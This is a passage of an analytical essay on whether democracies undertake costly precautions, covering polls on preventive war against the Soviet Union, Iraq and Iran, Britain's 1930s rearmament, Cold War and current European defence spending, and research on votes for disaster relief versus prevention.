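Allies may object even when voters do not. The United States supported a unanimous United Nations resolution against the Osirak raid. Bass reports in *A Surprise Out of Zion?* that the Suez operation in 1956 enraged President Eisenhower. When Israel was considering a strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007, Vice President Dick Cheney favoured it, but the secretaries of state and defence opposed it.

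### The war the United States did not start

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own. The idea became more popular after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 and the Korean War broke out the following June. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, argued for preventive war in a speech. A few days later an air force general, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week".

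Anderson lost his job, and President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". NSC-68, a major strategy paper written for Truman that year, had already rejected the idea on moral grounds, describing an unprovoked attack as "generally unacceptable to Americans". But it also predicted that the public "would probably rally in support of the war effort" once a war began. Its larger concern was that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and that many people would doubt that the war was just.

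Gallup's polls suggest that a preventive war against the Soviet Union would have been very unpopular, at least beforehand. In July 1950, 79% of Americans opposed declaring war on Russia and 15% were in favour. In August 1954, 76% rejected going to war while the United States still had the advantage in nuclear weapons, and 13% accepted it. That October, 64% thought a major war with Russia was bound to come sooner or later. Most of the people who expected a war evidently did not want to start it, even though they would have to fight it later on worse terms.

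Public opposition to war in this case does not show that people would reject prevention in general, because this war would have been extraordinarily destructive and risky. A 1948 war plan called for about 100 nuclear bombs and was expected to cause seven million Soviet casualties. The United States had only 50 bombs at the time, and 32 aircraft that could deliver them. Officials also feared that the Soviet army would respond by attacking western Europe. Gallup did not ask people why they opposed war, so we cannot tell whether they thought it was wrong or just too dangerous.

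Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in 1953, was more open to the idea. He wrote that year that if the arms race went on indefinitely, Americans might have to consider whether their "duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best moment. He had rejected the idea by the end of 1954, but Silverstone finds that his reasons were practical. He expected a Soviet counterattack to kill millions of Americans, and he did not know what anyone could do with the world after such a victory. He also thought it would be virtually impossible to get Congress to debate and declare war in secret. This last reason partly supports Kennan's institutional argument.

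Silverstone concludes that the early Cold War was not a fair test of Schweller's claim. No dictatorship has started a preventive nuclear war either, so America's restraint may have had little to do with democracy.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States stood to lose much less by attacking Iraq. In October 2002 Congress authorised President Bush to use force, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and with 77% of the Senate in favour. Silverstone read the transcripts of the debate and recorded the reasons each member gave.

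He found that 23% of the House members who took part, and 22% of senators, rejected preventive war on moral grounds. In the House, this was the most common argument against the war, made by 70% of those who voted no. In the Senate, about 87% of opponents said the war's costs were too high without an imminent threat or a link to the attacks of September 2001, while 65% rejected preventive war itself.

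Of the 22 senators who spoke against preventive war in principle, nine still supported the resolution authorising war with Iraq. Senator Richard Durbin proposed an amendment that would have allowed the president to use force only against an "imminent threat" from Iraq, instead of a "continuing threat". Thirty senators voted for the amendment, and after it failed, eight of them voted to authorise the war.

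Most supporters admitted that an Iraqi attack was not imminent, but they linked Iraq to terrorism. In each chamber, around 70% of them mentioned the attacks of September 2001 or warned that Iraq might help terrorists. Only about a quarter treated Iraq's suspected weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological) as a sufficient reason without this link. Speeches show which arguments politicians were willing to make in public, but not necessarily why they voted as they did. Elections were less than a month away, and a vote against the president could have hurt them politically.

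The public was also less consistent than Schweller's moral argument implies. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in the summer of 2002 to choose between deterring hostile states and attacking them first, they favored deterrence by 66% to 25%. Yet from November 2001 to January 2003, support for using force to remove Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, never fell below 50%.

That support was conditional. In a January 2003 Pew poll, 68% of respondents supported using force, but only 43% would do so if it meant thousands of American casualties, and only 26% if allies did not support it.

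| What the inspectors find | Favour force | Oppose force |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq is hiding weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 17% |
| Iraq is hiding the ability to make them easily | 46% | 47% |
| No weapons, but Iraq cannot prove it has none | 29% | 63% |
| No weapons, but inspectors cannot be sure | 28% | 62% |

These answers suggest that Americans would support a war over a danger that inspectors had confirmed, but not over one that might not exist. Yet most Americans supported the war when the United States invaded that March, even though the inspectors had found no such weapons. People may have trusted the president more than the inspectors, or not known how they would react until the invasion happened. In either case, we should be careful about treating answers to hypothetical questions as firm limits on what a government can do.

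Many Americans also thought Iraq had already harmed the United States. In October 2002, 79% of the war's supporters wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had played a role in the September 2001 attacks. Pew found that this belief predicted support for the war much better than beliefs about Iraqi nuclear weapons did. About 86% of supporters thought Iraq had nuclear weapons or was close to getting them, but so did 70% of opponents.

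This fits a remark by the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, quoted by Levy, that the American public supports really bold action only "in response to great anger or great fright". Brodie thought an enemy growing stronger would not frighten people enough. The Iraq War shows that a democracy can fight a preventive war with majority support, but many of the war's supporters thought they were responding to an attack on their own country.

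### A principle that bends

For *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, Silverstone (2004) commissioned a telephone survey of 800 registered voters to find out what Americans thought of preventive war itself. The interviews took place on 10–13 November 2003, about eight months after the invasion of Iraq. Silverstone predicted that people would reject preventive war as a general policy but become more supportive as the questions described the threat in more detail.

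*The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) reports that 76% of respondents agreed, as a general principle, that the United States should not attack states that posed no imminent threat, while 18% disagreed. Support for force was higher when the question described a specific danger. When it specified a country developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50% supported force and 43% opposed it. When it named Iran and suspected nuclear weapons, 47% supported force and 43% opposed it.

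Silverstone concluded that Americans have no general democratic norm against preventive war. The survey is good evidence that any such norm is weak, since many people dropped it once they had a particular weapon in mind. But their answers may have been consistent. Someone who opposes attacking states that pose no imminent threat might be thinking of countries that will never be dangerous, and a country building nuclear weapons is a more serious case. Silverstone also acknowledged that it is hard to separate people's moral views from what they expect a war to cost, whether they think it will succeed and how they feel about the leaders who want it.

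Feelings about leaders seem to have mattered a lot. Party and ideology best predicted people's answers to every question about the use of force. Conservatives and Republicans supported it by very large margins, liberals and Democrats opposed it by equally large margins, and moderates and independents were fairly evenly split. A president who wants a preventive war may therefore start with most of one party in favour and most of the other against, whatever the threat.

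The occupation of Iraq probably made Americans more reluctant to go to war to stop a future danger. By May 2004, Silverstone saw a steady decline in the belief that the war's costs were acceptable given whatever it had prevented. That September, *Poll Finds A Nation Chastened by War* (Lobe, 2004) reported on a Chicago Council on Foreign Relations survey in which strong majorities of both the public and the country's leaders opposed key security principles that Bush had set out since 2001.

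### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a full-scale attack on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Trump administration said one of its reasons was to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. This makes the war at least partly preventive, although other aims, such as replacing Iran's government, may have mattered as much. The United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and President Trump had claimed that those strikes "obliterated" the nuclear programme. In a Fox News poll as the new war began, 30% of Americans called the 2025 strikes mostly a success, 31% mostly a failure, and 37% said it was too soon to tell.

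Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) reviewed the American polls from the first two months of the war in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*. Support was between about 40% and 50% in the first days, and in the 30s in most polls after the first week.

| Pollster | Date (2026) | Support for the war or strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 28 February–2 March | 50% |
| CNN | 28 February–1 March | 41% |
| Marist | 2–4 March | 44% |
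| Quinnipiac | Early March | 40% |
| Quinnipiac | Late July | 30% |
| Ipsos | 13–15 March | 38% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 27–29 March | 35% |
| YouGov | 17 March | 35% |
| YouGov | 20 April | 31% |

The pollsters worded their questions differently, and support was lower when they asked about "war" than about "military action" or "strikes". So the drop from Fox's 50% to YouGov's 31% exaggerates how many people changed their minds. Changes over time in a single pollster's results are a better guide. YouGov's figure fell by four points in about a month, and Quinnipiac's fell by ten between March and July.

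The war did not gain majority support, and Trump's average approval fell from 41% just before it to 39% by 7 April. Some earlier crises produced a large rally effect, which is a short rise in support for a leader or policy at the start of a crisis or war. Approval of President Carter rose by 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and approval of George W. Bush rose by 39 points after the attacks of September 2001. Both rallies followed attacks on Americans, whereas the United States attacked first in 2026. This may partly explain the difference, though Iraq had not attacked the United States in 2003 either, and that war had majority support.

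Most Americans saw Iran as a threat. In the Fox poll, 61% said that it posed a real threat to national security. About a week later, Quinnipiac asked whether Iran had posed an imminent military threat before the war, and 59% said no. These were different polls, but they suggest that many people saw a danger without thinking that the United States had to act at once. In the Marist poll, 84% called Iran a threat of some kind, but only 44% called it a major one.

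Many people also thought the war would increase the danger. In CNN's first poll, 54% expected it to make Iran more of a threat to the United States, and only 28% expected it to make Iran less of one. A precaution is supposed to reduce a danger, so people who expected the war to increase it would have had reason to oppose the war even if it had required no sacrifice.

By mid-March, 66% of Americans wanted to end US involvement quickly, even if the country did not achieve all its goals, and 27% wanted to work to achieve them all, even if that took a long time, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Opinion was much closer in late April, when a ceasefire was in place and ABC News and the Washington Post asked about a peace deal. About 48% wanted a deal even if the terms were worse for the United States, and 46% wanted to push for a better one even if that meant more fighting.

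In a CBS/YouGov poll that month, seven in ten people wanted a deal to end the war as quickly as possible. CBS/YouGov then asked everyone except the 10% who had said no whether they would accept a deal that let Iran keep its enriched uranium, which would mean giving up on the preventive aim. As a share of the full sample, 35% would accept it, 24% would not and 30% were unsure. Many Americans seem not to have decided how much an Iranian bomb mattered, so it would be wrong to say that most had stopped caring about it.

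The fighting continued after the ceasefire of early April. The United States began a naval blockade on 13 April, and Iran withdrew its promise to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil tankers. The two sides extended the ceasefire several times, but both stepped up their strikes in July, and several Americans were killed. Ramsay and Gallagher wrote in August that the war seemed no closer to a resolution than in late April. In Quinnipiac's July poll, 60% of respondents opposed the war, and 66% said it had not been worth fighting.

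### Why was there no majority?

The lack of an imminent threat is the explanation that best fits Schweller's theory. It probably mattered, but it cannot be enough on its own, because most members of Congress who voted for the Iraq War admitted that Iraq was not about to attack. Unlike Iran, Iraq could be connected in people's minds to a recent catastrophe. In Silverstone's 2003 survey, 47% supported using force against an Iran suspected of developing nuclear weapons, which is within the range of early support for the actual attack in 2026. Perhaps the public's view of preventive war against Iran had hardly changed in 23 years, although the samples and questions were too different to be sure.

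Many people also doubted from the beginning that the war would succeed. Gelpi and his colleagues' work on casualties implies that support would be low if people expected the war to fail. In CNN's first poll, 56% thought a long conflict was likely, and 60% said Trump had no clear plan. Later polls on how the war was going were mixed. In mid-March, 54% told Pew it was going at least "somewhat well", though that was the middle option on Pew's scale. On YouGov's scale, which had a neutral middle option, 45% said the war was going badly and 28% said it was going well.

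Rising petrol prices do not explain why support for the war was so low to begin with, though news reports often blamed them. CNN found 60% disapproval in the first two days, before most people could have paid more for petrol. Higher prices may well have reduced support later. At the end of March, two-thirds of Americans expected petrol prices to get worse because of the war, and 56% expected the war to hurt their own finances.

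The Trump administration also did very little to prepare the public for the attack on Iran. The Bush administration spent months arguing for war with Iraq and won a vote in Congress before invading. The attack on Iran came as a surprise, and a week later 62% of voters told Quinnipiac that the Trump administration had not clearly explained its reasons. This plausibly explains the difference in public support for the two wars, since leaders have the most influence on opinion early in a conflict. But people who already distrusted Trump might have rejected any explanation he gave.

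That distrust is hard to separate from other reasons for opposing the war. In April, 89% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 20% of Republicans opposed it. Answers to other questions followed much the same pattern. For example, 89% of Democrats but 40% of Republicans expected the war to last for an extended period. A Democrat might have opposed the war because it looked likely to drag on, or might have expected it to drag on because Trump had started it. Partisanship probably explains why support never rose far above Trump's approval rating, but it explains less well why so many independents opposed the war, or why 54% of Republicans wanted a deal to end it as quickly as possible.

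We cannot tell from one war how much each of these causes mattered, because they were all present from the first weeks and many of the same people gave negative answers to all the questions. Comparing Iran with Iraq does not solve the problem, because the wars differed in the memory of a recent attack, the time spent on persuasion, the role of Congress and the party loyalties of the public, any of which could explain the difference in support. A conjoint experiment could help by asking people about imaginary wars in which the imminence of the threat, the chance of success, the price of petrol and the approval of Congress vary at random. But the Iraq polls suggest that reactions to imaginary wars may not predict reactions to a real one well.

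It is much clearer that the lack of majority support did not stop the war from starting. Schweller expected reluctant voters to restrain their leaders through elections or the legislature. Trump attacked without approval from Congress, although 59% of voters said afterwards that he should have got it. The constitution also barred him from running for president again. Ramsay and Gallagher thought in August that the war was adding to support for Democratic candidates in that year's congressional elections. If they were right, voters would be punishing the decision months after it was made, by voting against Republican members of Congress whose approval Trump had not sought.

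## Do democracies pay for defence before they are attacked?

Rearmament is a smaller sacrifice for the public than preventive war. A government can order more aircraft without anyone dying, and the aircraft may prevent a war. But taxpayers pay immediately for protection against an attack that may never come, and national accounts record how much they paid each year. Politicians and historians still argue about Britain in the 1930s, because Germany rearmed for years before the two countries fought.

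### Britain from 1933 to 1939

From 1919, British governments set defence budgets assuming there would be no great war for ten years. Winston Churchill, who later led the campaign for rearmament, helped keep those budgets small. As chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister) in the 1920s, he warned that failing to cut defence further could hand the next election to the socialists, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. The government dropped the ten-year assumption in 1932, after Japan attacked China. In November 1933, ten months after Hitler took power, the cabinet created a committee to study what it would cost to modernise the armed forces, according to the National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville*.

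A few weeks earlier the government had lost a by-election in East Fulham, in London. Its candidate supported rearmament, and many politicians took the result as a vote for pacifism, but voters may have had other reasons. *By-election in England* (The Press, 1933) quoted a London newspaper that called peace the main issue but also said East Fulham had "voted for better houses and not bigger battleships". The Conservatives had won the seat by 23,433 votes to 8,917 in 1931, when Labour collapsed across the country, so some swing back to Labour was likely in any case.

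The Peace Ballot of 1934–35 was ambiguous too. The League of Nations Union, a campaign group, ran this unofficial national questionnaire, and more than 11 million people answered it. Overwhelming majorities supported the League and wanted all countries to reduce their weapons by agreement. Yet about 6.8 million people said other nations should use military force, if necessary, to stop an aggressor, while 2.4 million said they should not, and there was no question on whether Britain should rearm.

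Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister in 1935, gave his own account of these years to the House of Commons on 12 November 1936, arguing that "a democracy is always two years behind the dictator". According to Hansard, he said the government had lost East Fulham by about 7,000 votes "on no issue but the pacifist". (The margin was under 5,000.) He asked whether "this pacific democracy would have rallied to that cry" if he had called an election in 1933 or 1934 to demand rearmament, and said he could think of nothing that would have made defeat more certain. He thought voters had learned of the danger over the winter of 1934–35, and that this let him win a mandate in the general election of November 1935.

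Churchill had rejected this argument earlier in the same debate. He said that ministers' responsibility for public safety was "absolute and requires no mandate", and that the government already had enormous majorities in Parliament. He added that spending a couple of million pounds early on machine tools and other preparations would have saved months without causing any serious political dispute. This last point is hard to answer, because even a government that feared the voters could have spent that much.

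The table gives yearly spending, calculated from the estimates of Crafts and Mills, in *Rearmament to the Rescue?*

| Year | Defence spending (£ million, 1938 prices) | Share of GDP | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 111 | 2.8% | Britain drops the ten-year assumption |
| 1933 | 115 | 2.8% | Hitler takes power; East Fulham |
| 1934 | 124 | 2.9% | Britain orders new air squadrons |
| 1935 | 139 | 3.1% | Government announces rearmament; general election |
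| 1936 | 178 | 3.8% | German troops enter the Rhineland |
| 1937 | 233 | 4.8% | Government plans £1,500 million over five years |
| 1938 | 328 | 6.6% | Germany annexes Austria; Munich agreement |

Other series give different levels, partly because they use financial years and other definitions of defence. Hansard (1953) gives an official figure of about 7½% of gross national product for 1938–39. But Britain clearly more than doubled the share of national output it spent on defence before anyone attacked it, and most of the increase came after the 1935 election.

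### Did voters hold Britain back?

Baldwin's explanation can only cover the years before that election. Even for those years, it is evidence only of what he believed about voters, because Britain had no regular opinion polls until 1937. He may have been right that an election on rearmament in 1933 would have been a disaster, but he did not have to call one that year.

Baldwin's 1935 campaign did little to test how much defence spending voters would accept. Churchill reminded the House that Baldwin had promised "there will be no great armaments". According to Crafts and Mills, the cabinet agreed in late 1935 to spend £1,075 million over the five years from 1936, or about £215 million a year, compared with £125 million in 1934–35. So voters had given Baldwin a mandate for rearmament without knowing what it would cost, and they did not get another general election until 1945.

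After 1935, ministers talked more about the economy. Baldwin told the Commons that Churchill's plan to give a new ministry compulsory powers over industry would alarm business and weaken the country's finances. Neville Chamberlain, chancellor until he succeeded Baldwin in 1937, agreed. *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (Tinline, 2026) quotes a letter in which Chamberlain told his sister that following Churchill's advice would do trade an injury "from which it would take generations to recover". The Treasury regarded a strong economy as a weapon because it expected Britain to win a long war by outproducing Germany.

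Chamberlain probably overestimated the harm. Unemployment was still about 10% in 1936, so some of the workers who built aircraft would otherwise have had no job. Crafts and Mills estimate that GDP in 1938 would have been up to 5% lower without rearmament. But they think people at the time were right to worry that heavy government spending would raise interest rates.

Industry was a separate obstacle. The Council on Geostrategy's *Lessons from the 1930s* describes a severe shortage of skilled labour and firms that did not want to switch to military work. The government allowed arms companies a guaranteed profit of 10%, later cut to 7.5%, and dropped a planned windfall tax because companies opposed it.

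In contrast to Baldwin's account, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war for ever. By 1936 the leaders believed that Germany was already ahead, but that British rearmament would reverse the balance by the end of the decade, so they made concessions to Hitler to postpone the fight. On this view, Britain was slow because of its leaders' strategy, and voters had little influence.

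Britain strengthened its air defences in the year after the Munich agreement of September 1938. Engelsberg Ideas reports that only six of the air force's 26 home-defence fighter squadrons had the most modern fighters at the time of Munich, compared with 26 of 39 when war broke out a year later. The coastal radar stations were also working by then.

However, a delay can be useful without being the purpose of a policy. Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, points out that Chamberlain refused to speed up rearmament after Munich, although colleagues urged him to. A history of British war production on ibiblio states that until the end of 1938 the government did not think war probable, and that it intended its rearmament programmes to impress aggressors and reassure the public. This is hard to reconcile with the view that leaders were trying to delay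 a war they expected. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence*, also challenged Ripsman and Levy, who replied in the same exchange.

Some leaders may have cared about both winning votes and buying time. *When states appease* presents Chamberlain as caught between demands for security and strong electoral reasons to spend money at home, a conflict that concessions to Germany eased. The records fit this mixture of motives better than either motive alone. Fear of voters plausibly delayed the start of rearmament, while worries about money, labour shortages and the hope of deterring Hitler slowed it. This evidence does not establish that the public would have refused to pay more.

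The United States, with an ocean on either side, waited longer. Frontier Economics' *Comparisons are odious* puts US defence spending at 2.4% of GDP in 1933 and dates the rise from 1941. Congress had already voted for a much larger navy and a peacetime draft in 1940, after Germany conquered France. But the draft was so contentious that in August 1941, four months before Pearl Harbor, the House of Representatives extended soldiers' service by 203 votes to 202.

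### Schweller on why states fail to arm

Randall Schweller, who claimed that democracies do not start preventive wars, also tried to explain why states fail to arm against dangerous rivals. Schweller, in *Unanswered Threats*, calls this "underbalancing". It includes failing to recognise a threat, choosing not to react to it, and responding too feebly. He blames four domestic conditions, which E-International Relations' *Review* lists:

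- **Elite consensus:** whether leaders agree that there is a threat and how serious it is.
- **Elite cohesion:** whether lasting internal divisions split the leadership.
- **Social cohesion:** whether the society is politically and socially united.
- **Government vulnerability:** whether the government is too weak or unstable to carry out a costly policy.

Disagreement among leaders makes a government less willing to arm, while its own weakness or a divided society makes it less able to raise the money and soldiers. A cabinet that might fall next month has little reason to impose a tax that will pay for aircraft in three years' time.

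Britain fits the theory only in part. Its leaders disagreed about rearmament. Churchill suggested in 1936 that as much as 30% of industrial capacity might go to arms, while Chamberlain feared that such a plan would create an overbearing state. Labour was split as well. At its 1936 conference, Tinline writes, Hugh Dalton wanted to rearm against fascism abroad, while the party's leader, Clement Attlee, feared that militarism would bring fascism to Britain. But the government was not weak. It had won two huge majorities, and on the day of Baldwin's speech it defeated an opposition amendment by 337 votes to 131. France, with its short-lived governments and bitter conflict between left and right, is a better example of the theory's other conditions.

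In Schweller's theory, slow responses are not particular to democracies. He also tests it on the 1860s war between Paraguay and an alliance of Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, none of which was a modern democracy. If he is right, a united democracy should arm sooner than a divided dictatorship.

One weakness of this theory is that leaders nearly always disagree to some extent, and historians look for disagreement most carefully in the states that failed. Another is that unclear evidence may cause both the disagreement and the delay, in which case a more united elite might make the wrong decision faster. The theory would be easier to test if researchers measured division among leaders in advance, including in states that turned out to face no serious threat.

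### Forty years of the Cold War

Western democracies spent heavily for four decades to deter a war with the Soviet Union that never came. This is the best evidence that a democratic public will keep paying for a precaution.

But the money came only after war broke out in Korea. NSC-68, the strategy paper that rejected preventive war, called in April 1950 for a rapid military build-up. It included no cost estimate, and President Truman, who was trying to hold the defence budget to about $13.5 billion, asked his officials for one. In June, North Korea invaded the South. Truman approved the paper's conclusions that September, and Congress provided roughly $48 billion for defence in the financial year that had just begun. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later said that Korea had saved him and his colleagues.

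American defence spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1950 to about 14% in 1953. Some of the increase paid for the fighting in Korea, but much of it went on nuclear weapons, aircraft and troops for Europe. In 1960, seven years after the armistice, the share was still about 9%. The Korean War persuaded people that the Soviet bloc would use force, although the war did not itself put the United States in danger of invasion.

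Britain also rearmed. Hansard's 1953 figures put its defence spending at 12% of gross national product in 1952–53, far above the level on the eve of the Second World War. The share then fell in most years, to 7.1% in 1960 and 5.4% in 1973 (Hansard, 1974). The same happened in much of Western Europe, according to figures in Hansard (1971).

| Country | Defence share of gross national product, 1958 | 1969 |
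|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| France | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Netherlands | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Italy | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| Belgium | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| West Germany | 3.4% | 4.1% |

West Germany, which would have been the first battlefield, was the only one of the six whose share rose. Some of the early spending was for a current war rather than a precaution, since France was fighting in Algeria in 1958. A falling share did not always mean a smaller budget. The Institute for Fiscal Studies notes that British defence spending has risen substantially in real terms since the Second World War, but more slowly than the economy. Economic growth therefore let governments maintain their forces while taking a smaller share of citizens' income.

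Americans also restricted the ways they would contribute to defence. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) traces these limits to a long-standing American distrust of central power, which led voters and business groups to oppose the government's plans. Congress repeatedly refused Truman's proposal for universal military training. It kept a selective draft, but ended it in 1973, after the Vietnam War. To avoid high taxes and deficits, President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons, which cost less than a large army.

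Friedberg argues that these limits helped the United States by keeping it from damaging its economy and freedoms as the Soviet Union did. His history suggests that how much a public will bear can depend on the type of burden. Americans paid for missiles for decades but resisted a year of compulsory service for every young man.

### When people have had enough

Public demand for defence can fall even when nobody has changed their mind about the danger. Christopher Wlezien explained why in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). American surveys regularly ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on defence. Wlezien treated the answers as a comparison:

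demand for more spending = preferred spending − actual spending

Someone who wants the country to spend 6% of GDP on defence will answer "too little" when it spends 5% and "too much" when it spends 7%, even though their preference hasn't changed. Wlezien compared the survey answers with the money Congress had approved and found that demand for more defence spending fell as spending rose. Demand also rose when Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union grew, which suggests that the preferred level of spending changes with the apparent threat.

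The early 1980s are a clear example. In 1980, soon after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, more than half of Americans thought the country spent too little on defence. Spending rose quickly under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and by 1983 only about a quarter still thought it was too low. The public may have been content with the increase it had asked for, and a politician would have been wrong to read the polls as a demand to reverse it.

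The model depends on people having at least a rough idea of whether spending is rising. It also cannot be used to find the largest budget they would accept, because "about right" is a view only about the current one.

### Paying for threats that were not there

The Cold War also produced a false alarm. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, showing that it had powerful rockets. A secret report to Eisenhower the next month recommended tens of billions of dollars of extra spending, and American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind, leaving a "missile gap". By September 1961 American intelligence had used satellite photographs to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was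 lower still. The United States was ahead, but Kennedy's government still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because he had seen photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union. He resisted much of the pressure to spend, but he could not reveal the evidence. Voters therefore could not check the claim, and Kennedy risked little by exaggerating it.

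People who correctly foresee a danger can still misjudge its size. Baldwin told the Commons in 1936 that Churchill's estimate of German air strength was "definitely too high". Churchill was still the better judge of where Germany was heading, but a government that had planned its air force around his figures might have spent money on the wrong things, and would have bought many aircraft that were soon out of date. The Council on Geostrategy reports that 238 of the 406 fighters available to the RAF in October 1938 were obsolete or nearly so.

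Mueller and Stewart's estimates suggest that America overspent on homeland security for longer, since the extra spending was still hard to justify a decade after September 2001. If people thought this spending was too high, the thermostat should eventually have brought it down. Perhaps people did not think it was too high, or perhaps no politician wanted to be the one who cut it before the next attack.

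### Europe rearms again

After the Cold War, European governments cut defence spending to a level they could keep only if the threat did not return. British spending fell from 3.2% of GDP in 1990–91 to 2.3% in 2024–25, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Hansard (1993) puts the combined spending of NATO's European members at about 2.7% of GDP in 1992.

NATO set a guideline in 2006 that members should spend 2% of GDP on defence. In 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, members formally promised to reach it. The Institute for Government reports that only three met the target that year. Crimea was a warning, but it had little immediate effect in Britain. ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026) shows British defence spending falling from 2.23% of GDP in 2013 to 2.02% in 2015. Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, and 23 members met the target in 2024. NATO expected all of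 them to meet it in 2025.

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies agreed to aim for 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for the armed forces and 1.5% for related needs such as infrastructure and cyber security. Poland, which borders both Ukraine and Russian territory, was already spending more than 4% on defence. Spain said it could meet its military commitments for much less than 3.5%. President Trump has also given governments a reason to rearm, besides Russia, by making them doubt that the United States would defend them.

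Britain plans to raise defence spending more slowly than the rhetoric suggests. The Spectator cites NATO figures showing that British defence spending as a share of GDP rose by just 0.18 percentage points between 2014 and 2025. The Institute for Government points out that some governments met the 2% target partly by counting other spending as defence. In 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised 2.5% by 2027, and his government now aims for 3.5% by 2035. He has since talked of reaching 3% by 2029.

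Today's leaders give up very little by making promises for 2035, so what governments give up now is better evidence of what they think voters will bear. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Britain chose to pay for its first increase in defence spending by cutting overseas aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3%. Most of the people who lose from that cut cannot vote in Britain. Germany relaxed its constitutional limit on debt to borrow for defence, which postponed the choice between higher taxes and cuts to welfare.

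A survey that asks only whether defence spending should rise lets people postpone the choice too. To learn how much people will accept, researchers have to state a cost and vary it. The experiment on support for Ukraine varied the amount of aid, but expressed it only as a share of GDP, not as higher taxes or a smaller pension. Tinline notes that in polls, young Britons' attitudes to a break with the United States seem to contradict their attitudes to the extra spending it would require. He suggests that the consequences may still be too abstract for them.

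### What released the money, and for how long

A focusing event is a sudden, widely seen harm that puts a neglected danger on the political agenda. The fall of France, Pearl Harbor and the invasion of South Korea were such events, and the largest increases in American defence spending before 1960 followed them. Homeland security spending surged after the attacks of September 2001, and most of Europe's recent increase in defence spending came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Sputnik harmed nobody but had a similar effect on American politics. Britain in the 1930s is the closest to an exception because it began to rearm in 1935 without a single disaster to prompt it, but its spending rose fastest in 1938, when Germany took Austria and part of Czechoslovakia.

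In most of these cases the harm fell on another country. A public seems to need to see an attack before it will pay for defence, but the attack can be on someone else. Officials had often made plans beforehand. The British committee of 1933 and NSC-68 had described the danger and what to do about it, so the British and American governments could spend the money quickly once it became available.

These cases are all famous because the spending was large. A government that raised its defence budget a little each year because of a forecast would attract much less attention, so the list probably overstates how often governments wait for a shock before taking precautions.

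The effects lasted much longer in the United States than in Britain. American defence spending stayed above its 1950 share of GDP until the late 1970s, partly because of the war in Vietnam. Britain's share nearly halved between 1954 and 1973, although the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew greatly over that period.

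## Do voters reward governments that spend on preventing disasters?

Floods, storms and fires are common enough for researchers to measure their costs, and they strike different places at different times. This lets researchers compare how places vote after the government spends money there, whether to prepare for a disaster or to recover from one.

### Votes for relief, none for prevention

The best-known evidence that prevention wins no votes comes from Healy and Malhotra, who combined election results, federal spending records and disaster damage for the 3,141 counties of the United States (except those in Alaska, which does not report votes by county). They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted the federal money each county received in the three years before each election. They used the programme code on each payment to separate relief from prevention. Relief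 included compensation for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Prevention included flood control, earthquake planning and training for firefighters. They left out a large programme of grants to fire departments after September 2001, because most of that money was meant for dealing with terrorism.

A county that floods often may vote differently from one that rarely floods for unrelated reasons. Healy and Malhotra therefore used county fixed effects, which compare each county with itself at other elections, and year fixed effects, which remove national swings. This let them test whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when federal spending there was unusually high.

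Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the governing party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of prevention spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error rules out a reward anywhere near as large as the one for relief.

Over the same period, the government's priorities moved further towards relief.

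| Three years before the election of | Relief per person | Prevention per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

One reason voters did not respond may be the small amounts in the prevention column. Few people would notice 53 cents' worth of drainage and training spread over three years, whatever they thought of prevention.

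Relief spending won votes for the president's party only when it went directly to individuals. Spending on collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no votes, and neither did spending on levees. Only 0.4% of prevention spending went to individuals, so the study provides little evidence about whether voters would reward prevention money paid directly to them. Its results are equally consistent with voters disliking prevention and with voters rewarding direct payments but ignoring public works.

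Healy and Malhotra also tested some possible explanations for the missing reward. Voters did not respond more to spending in the last year before an election, so short memories are probably not the cause. They also did not reward prevention projects that began and ended within one presidential term, even though the president who funded them was still in office when they ended. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

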